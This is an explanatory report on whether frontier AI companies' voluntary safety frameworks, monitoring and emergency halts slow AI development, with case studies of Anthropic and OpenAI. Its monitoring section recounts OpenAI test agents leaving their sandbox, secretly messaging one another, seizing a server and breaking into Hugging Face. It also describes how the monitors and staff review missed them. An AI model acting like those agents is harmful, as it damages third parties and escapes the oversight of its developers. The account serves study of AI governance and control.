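# Can Voluntary Safety Measures by AI Companies Slow Frontier AI Development?

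## What slowing frontier AI development would mean

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies that do this, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier developers. Several of them have promised to watch their models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check their work, publish what they find and stop if the risks grow too large. These are voluntary measures, which are safety practices that no law required a company to adopt, even if a law later enforces them.

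Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed that by August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back and OpenAI was pausing some development, though there was no formal agreement to slow down. Siegler also noted that cynics suspect the companies want to shut out competitors, want to rein in spending before selling shares to the public, or have run out of computing power. Whatever the motive, holding back a finished model affects the pace of AI differently from pausing development.

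### How a frontier model comes about

The main input to frontier AI development is computing power, or compute, which requires specialised chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of competing developers in which each developer divides its compute among three uses: serving customers, training stronger models (capability research), and making models less likely to cause harm (safety research). All three use the same chips, so compute taken from one use becomes available for another.

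The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a sequence of stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict this data and picks up broad knowledge of language and the world. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pretraining is often the stage that needs the most compute, according to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

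Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't suited to any particular purpose. Developers then shape it with further training. For this report, the most important method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. People can judge success, or a program can check it, as with a mathematics answer or a piece of code. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They also connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it search the web or operate a computer.

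A company usually uses a finished model internally, including by its own researchers, before releasing it to the public. This internal deployment can also take place without a public release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about models in internal use. If the company releases the model, it may offer access through an app or a programming interface, and can later withdraw that access. It may instead publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training), which it cannot recall.

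Two features of this process complicate any attempt to slow it. First, the stages overlap, so a company can pretrain one model while it applies RL to another and sells a third. Second, models help build their successors by writing code and running experiments, which speeds up research. This would become recursive self-improvement if AI systems built more capable successors without human involvement.

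### Where a company could stop

A company can call a halt at any stage, and each halt leaves something else running.

| Point of the halt | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during pretraining | The next, usually larger, base model | RL on existing models, internal use, sales |
| During RL | Gains in skill for the model in training | Pretraining of another model, use of earlier versions |
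| Before internal deployment | Use of the newest model by the company's researchers | Training, and research with older models |
| Before release | Access for customers and the public | All work inside the company |
| After release | Access through the company's own services | All work inside the company, and use of any published weights |

Which part of development a company halts matters more now than it did a few years ago. Capability gains used to come largely from bigger pretraining runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from giving models more compute while they work on a problem. A company that stopped scaling up pretraining but changed nothing else could therefore keep improving its models.

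Companies' safety policies distinguish between stopping a release and stopping development. A safety framework is a company's published policy that sets out which capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires adequate safeguards against misuse before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability. For a model that reaches "Critical", it requires them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model.

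A halt to capability research can take several forms. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares a pause in which all compute goes to customers with one in which the freed compute goes to safety research. Another option is to let research continue but only with an older model, which is nine months behind in an example Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that a company was following these rules than to notice that it hadn't released a model publicly, because they would have to see how it divides its compute or which model its researchers use.

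### Release delay, company delay and frontier delay

Suppose a developer, Alder, finishes a model on 1 March but delays its public release until 1 June because it worries that criminals will use the model to break into computer systems. Meanwhile, Alder's researchers use the model every day to write code and plan experiments, and they start training its successor on schedule.

The *release delay* is how much later a finished model reaches the public than it otherwise would have, which here is three months. The *company delay* is how much later a developer's own best model, released or not, reaches a given capability. Here it is zero, because Alder had the model on 1 March in either case and the successor is on time. The *frontier delay* is how much later the best model of any developer reaches a given capability. It is also zero, because a model counts toward the frontier once it exists,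 even if customers can't use it yet.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the delay being three months. Alder could withhold the model from the public for a year, and the frontier delay would still be zero if internal work continued at the same pace. The pace might even rise, because Alder could use the chips that would have served the new model's customers for capability research in the meantime.

Some effects push the other way. Alder forgoes revenue from the new model and learns nothing from how the public uses it. Its competitors cannot train their own models on the new model's outputs, a technique called distillation that gives weaker developers a cheap way to catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. A release delay can therefore slow followers by preventing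 distillation, without slowing the leader in the same way.

If the example is changed so that Alder also stops all capability research for three months from 1 March, the company delay is no longer zero, but it is not necessarily three months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the open question of whether a leading developer's capabilities grow at the old rate when it resumes larger training runs after a break, or catch up to where they would have been.

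In Gan's model, a company that delays its research later recovers part of the lost time, because its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. The model runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens this only to 22.1 months. Under the same equations, a three-month halt delays the end point by about 1.1 months if it comes at the very start and about 2.6 months if it comes at month 15, when research is moving much faster. These figures describe a hypothetical scenario and are not estimates for any real company. The halt figures also assume that new chips keep arriving during the halt and that half of all compute goes back to capability research afterwards.

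How much one company's delay slows the frontier depends on its competitors. Suppose Alder leads, its halt sets it back three months, and a rival, Birch, is two months behind and does not slow down. Birch then reaches each new level two months after Alder would have, so the frontier is delayed by two months. If Birch had been even with Alder, the frontier would not have been delayed.

Measuring any of the three delays means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A company may announce that it has postponed a model by a month, but ordinary engineering problems might have made it miss the original date anyway. Claims about delay deserve more confidence when the company had set a date or started a training run before the safety concern arose.

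### Timing and direction

The timing of development changes when the same systems arrive later, and its direction changes when different systems arrive or the same ones arrive only with safeguards. If Alder has a model ready on 1 March and releases it unchanged on 1 June, it has changed only the timing. If it spends those three months building a filter that stops the model from helping with break-ins, it has also changed the direction, because the public gets a different product. If the filter had been ready on 1 March, Alder could have released the model with it that day and changed the direction without any delay.

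The two pauses in Gan's comparison differ in whether safety research continues. In one, all compute goes to customers, so dedicated safety research stops along with capability research. In the other, the freed compute goes to safety research, and the developer returns to capability research knowing more about how to control what it builds. Gan assumes that this knowledge carries over to later, stronger models. In the scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That figure comes from fitting Gan's model to the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

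In this model, delay can do harm if safety research yields nothing. Each step to a stronger system adds danger, and so does each month spent with a system that is already dangerous. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds to the second kind of danger.

That argument covers only what happens inside the developer. Delay by itself could also help governments and other institutions, which need time to gather evidence about new systems and build the capacity to govern them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the pace of development as one of the obstacles to this work. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on what the company or others do with the time, and a delay in which the company learned nothing could still help if others used it to prepare.

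### Monitoring, auditing and reporting

Most voluntary measures produce information. In monitoring, a company continually observes what its own models can do and what they do during training, internal use and public use. In auditing, someone independent of the company examines its models or safeguards and judges whether they are what the company claims. Reporting means giving the findings to people who did not produce them, such as a board of directors, a government or the public. The best-known public report is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

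None of these measures slows development by itself, apart from the time the tests take. Suppose Alder's monitoring shows a model breaking into a computer it had no permission to touch, an auditor confirms the finding, and a report describes it. Training continues until someone with authority over it decides to slow or stop it. The finding may make that decision more likely, because a board finds it harder to ignore a danger on record and a regulator or customer may react to it.

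Companies have made voluntary safety commitments in three main rounds. Fifteen US companies made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and METR counts four more that have joined since. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that an internal team and a board committee at each company must make sure problems are fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed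 up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord sets no limit on how fast the signatories develop AI.

### Two yardsticks

Judging whether one model reached a given capability later than another would have requires a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the score combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and that models score higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark because it links benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

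Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected result of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is the benchmark's slope, a measure of how sharply it separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model at 145 should score 48 percent and a model at 150 should score 72 percent. The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixes it by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its record of the highest scores goes by release date, so a model that a company keeps to itself does not appear there, and a release delay can look like a delay of the frontier.

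The other measure is log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have 1.39.

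Tokens that the model considered unlikely raise that average a lot. In an example from *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), a model gave the fragment "distort" in a piece of scientific writing a probability of about two in a million, which adds about 13 to the sum before averaging. Log-perplexity directly measures the skill a model learns in pretraining, while the ECI also reflects what the model gains from RL and other later training.

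## Safety frameworks and promises to stop

Monitoring, audits and reports slow development only if someone acts on what they reveal. Companies write safety frameworks to settle in advance when they will act and how. Under these frameworks, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. A framework delays development when a model becomes dangerous before its protections are ready. Otherwise, development can continue at much the same pace.

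### From threshold to decision

Safety frameworks start from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity. The first is being able to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

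Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example, larger training runs and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 in one year, or 9 in all. A year at double speed would bring two such years of progress, a factor of 81.

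The company then tests its models against the thresholds, and the results are often unclear. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with real participants could provide clearer evidence, but they take so long that stronger models exist by the time the trials finish.

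If a model has reached a threshold, or might have, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough. These include filters against misuse, security against theft of the model's weights, and controls on what the model can do by itself. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. Google DeepMind (2025), which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, explicitly judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some domains.

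The three companies differ most in what happens when a safeguard is missing.

| Company | Before release | During development or internal use | If the safeguard is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Adequate safeguards at High or above | Adequate safeguards at Critical | No release at High; at Critical, development must meet the requirement too |
| Anthropic | At least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Published safety goals and regular risk reports | A promised delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
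| Google DeepMind | A review of the safety case at a critical capability level | The same review before large-scale internal use, for levels that concern AI research | The company judges whether the risk is acceptable |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has since adopted safety cases as well. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model now needs a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment.

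In every case the company judges its own evidence, and the standard leaves it room for discretion. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the 2025 safeguards against misuse go in a sensible direction but leave unclear how much assurance would be enough. Some laws now require companies to publish frameworks, although OpenAI (2026) says parts of its own go beyond what the law requires.

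### The promise to stop, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet follow the safety procedures they required (Anthropic, 2023). "Scaling" covered gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute, so Anthropic could not have kept the promise merely by capping the size of training runs. The company called the promise perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

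The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its 2023 models at ASL-2. It had to secure the weights before training a model dangerous enough for ASL-3, and guard against misuse before deploying one inside or outside the company.

Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests so that they triggered while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger point. With this margin, a model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests could grow fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below that point.

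If a test triggered and the protections existed, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training could resume only once the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In the announcement, Anthropic presented the arrangement as an incentive to solve the safety problems, because doing so would allow further scaling.

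The one exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe. According to a footnote, dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous.

Anthropic loosened the rules in stages. Version 2.0, in October 2024, lengthened the test interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because the company thought no one could yet calculate such a margin reliably. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, points out that this version also widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy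 models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned many stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In the July text, it promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

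Neither promise covers a model below the research threshold. An April 2026 clarification states that Anthropic can still choose to pause in any other circumstances.

The first situation is narrower than the old promise, but it covers the case in which stopping would slow frontier development the most, because no rival is close behind. The weak point is that Anthropic, as it concedes, will often lack the information to tell whether this situation applies.

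OpenAI made an allowance for competitors earlier, in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company had reserved the right to change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

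OpenAI starts with the full requirement and may lower it if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic starts with a lower requirement and raises it if rivals behave well or fall far enough behind.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused to build safeguards while the others continued with weak ones, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The company that paused would also lose its influence over the field and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The world could end up less safe than if that company had kept going.

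Anthropic also gave the practical reason that its old policy pointed toward safeguards no company could build alone. RAND, a research organisation, says its highest standard of protection for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund also report a worry that if crossing a threshold places heavy demands on a company, the company has a reason not to admit that its model has crossed it.

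The argument holds only if Anthropic's safeguards are better than those of the companies that would replace it at the frontier, its presence there makes others safer, and its pause would not lead others to slow down. All three conditions are disputable, and any developer that considers itself the responsible one could make the same argument. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

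Critics such as Williams and Freund argue that a company that paused would credibly signal that the danger was serious, and might prompt the collective action that Anthropic wants. They say a risk report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would not have that effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as precedent. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

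Others object to how Anthropic described the change. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive, and argued that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start if it had intended one. The 2023 text supports this reading, since its emergency exception was narrow and a footnote ruled out other companies' behaviour as an excuse. But the promise was already conditional by 2024.

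Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather the company admit this openly than make a promise and then invoke the exception to avoid keeping it. If they are right, version 3.0 removed less delay than its text suggests, but it also removed a standard by which outsiders could have judged the company.

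### Claude Opus 4

The first important test of Anthropic's safety framework came in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter level as a precaution. The safeguards included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers.

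Anthropic counts this as a success for the policy, which it says pushed the company to build better filters. It also says it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and its account does not mention pausing training or postponing a release. The policy set a lower bar for internal use than for public release. Since October 2024 it had called for access controls and monitoring inside the company, while general access required safeguards that could withstand intensive attempts to break them.

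Two revisions shortly before the release of Opus 4 had made the requirements easier to meet. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model any further, but the company dropped this rule on 31 March 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal the model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the earlier rules would have delayed the model's release. The threshold is known to have led Anthropic to release the model with filters, but there is no sign that it changed the release date.

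### GPT-6 Astra

The effect on development was more visible with OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased model. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

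Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began a restricted rollout on 3 September.

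| Part of development | What OpenAI held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training | RL on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests under stricter controls |
| Internal use | Astra activities below the new security standard | Activities that met the standard |
| Release | Astra, until 3 September; its most advanced cyber abilities, for longer | Access to earlier models |

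Astra's threshold was only part of the reason for these halts. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra took no part, but OpenAI says it paused certain RL training for two weeks after the incident to secure its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The stop on less secure Astra work follows most directly from the framework's rule for Critical models, but the two-week RL pause might have happened without any threshold.

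The formal designation does not seem to have stopped any further training. By 1 September OpenAI had already restarted its largest run and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework had its effect earlier, when the company chose to act on the possibility that the designation would apply.

Under this arrangement, the delay lasts as long as it takes to build the safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first, which could give that research a head start.

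OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research," so the company's research was probably delayed, but the length of the delay is unknown. The largest run was on hold on 18 August and restarted ten days later, but OpenAI has published neither the run's original start date nor an estimate of how much progress it lost. The release delay is just as hard to calculate. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had given notice of its plan to delay Astra, but the company had not announced a release date from which to measure the delay.

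OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions at release would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. These limits affected who could use Astra's abilities but did not prevent OpenAI from training a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company later held back too.

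### What compliance scores measure

Several groups have tried to check whether companies keep their promises more generally. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Because only public evidence counted, a zero could mean poor security or good security that the company had not disclosed.

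The Seoul commitments of 2024 bear more directly on speed because their signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. By METR's count, only eight of the twenty signatories had published conditions for halting development. The number of frameworks also doesn't reflect changes in their strength. Anthropic, for example, had one both before and after it dropped its pause commitment.

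The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The grades combine published evidence with the reviewers' judgment, and a different panel might weigh the areas differently.

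Companies also check their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests, arguing that rushing made them worse. Anthropic now also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe.

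None of these scores measures delay. Most of the commitments concern testing, security and disclosure, so a company can publish every document, pass every review and still train its next model on schedule. A company that postpones a training run for months without announcing it gains no marks. Even full compliance with a framework causes no delay if the safeguards are always ready in time, or if the company sets its thresholds so high that no model reaches them. To estimate the effect on speed, an assessor would need dated internal records of when each run was due to start, what stopped it, and what the company did with the chips in the meantime.

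## Monitoring and emergency halts

OpenAI's account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 comes close to such a record. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The account gives dates for what the agents did, which alarms went off, who investigated them and what OpenAI shut down. It shows how monitoring can lead to an emergency halt (a stop to training, testing or use in response to an incident or alarm) and how that process can fail before any halt.

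### From record to restart

Monitoring restrains development only if several things happen in order. The company has to record what its models do, and something in the record has to raise an alarm. Someone then has to review the alarm, and someone with the authority to halt the work has to do so. Finally, the company needs a standard for deciding when work can resume. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the incident, listed detection, triage, investigation, response and external reporting. OpenAI has added much of the detail since July.

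OpenAI records evidence from its computer systems, such as logins and network traffic, and from its models, including the tools they use and their chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every training or test run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models. By November, it was also monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

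The alarm works in stages. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. The investigators examine the whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern.

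The most serious alerts page OpenAI's safety, security and research teams at any hour, and OpenAI lets the people on call end the experiment. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded.

The standard for restarting is less settled. After the July incident, OpenAI cleared work case by case. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so the decision stays within OpenAI, which has an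 interest in resuming.

Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). If a fixed stock of chips had to cover both, OpenAI could run about 17 percent less inference than without monitoring. The loss across a whole reinforcement learning run would be smaller, because training also uses computing power to update the model. Unlike the delay from a halt, this loss continues for as long as the monitoring does.

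### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They also left messages for one another on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. During the incident, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were from the unsolved group.

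| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the internal server | No halt |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed messages and internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff let the test continue |
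| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff took it offline, tightened access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and began messaging again | No halt |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed login details and broke into Hugging Face | No halt |
| 13–19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own research systems | An alarm on 19 July started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut down the tests | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

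Monitoring first failed at the review stage. On 27 June the responders traced the alarm to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. Unusual network activity may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. A different team had seen messages and forbidden internet access a month earlier. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

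The July outage halted OpenAI's cyber tests for about two days. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests without understanding why the agents were behaving this way. The repair fixed only the flaws that staff had found, and a day later the agents got back on the internet through others.

After that, 11 days passed before an alarm led OpenAI to stop the agents, and that alarm concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found login details that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen.

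The agents' written reasoning could have exposed their behaviour earlier. One described an action against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized." OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the evidence was there to read, but OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so success on this case is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. Speed also matters, because an alert and a review under the new rules could take an hour, and during the incident one agent set another a six-minute deadline.

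OpenAI then widened the shutdown as it learned what had happened. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outgoing network access for this class of research work. It also paused frontier inference on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. By 23 July it had locked the weights and reported that every workload involving the research model's family was shut down. Two days later it stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed. A company that decides to halt a model also needs to know everywhere the model is running.

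### The halts of 2026

OpenAI's further halts extended beyond the models involved in the break-in. In the table, the July rows cover the incident, and the August dates show when the wider restrictions ended or became public.

| OpenAI halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, early July | Server outage and signs of a break-in | Cyber tests and the affected server | Other research, with tighter access | About two days | Repairs and new access limits |
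| Research model, from 20 July | Alarm on 19 July and the link to Hugging Face | ExploitGym, the research model and its derivatives, and some other frontier inference | Customer products | Varied; ExploitGym was still off in late August | Case-by-case clearance under stricter controls |
| RL pause, announced 18 August | Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | Stronger research security and wider monitoring |
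| Largest planned RL run | The same two developments | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August, from an unpublished start date | Tested safeguards and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
| September pause | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | AI agents testing OpenAI's defences | 11 days | Repairs, stronger containment and better monitoring |

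"Aligned" here means that a model behaves as its developer intends and responds to human oversight. Fortune (2026) confirms that research and customer-facing work continued during the August restrictions. OpenAI also disclosed in July that it had suspended the internal deployment of a model built for long-running tasks. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It later postponed a pretraining run, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, so this was not an emergency halt.

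The September pause began after a model used a configuration error to get limited web access from an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it paused frontier training on 20 September and resumed RL training and inference on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed.

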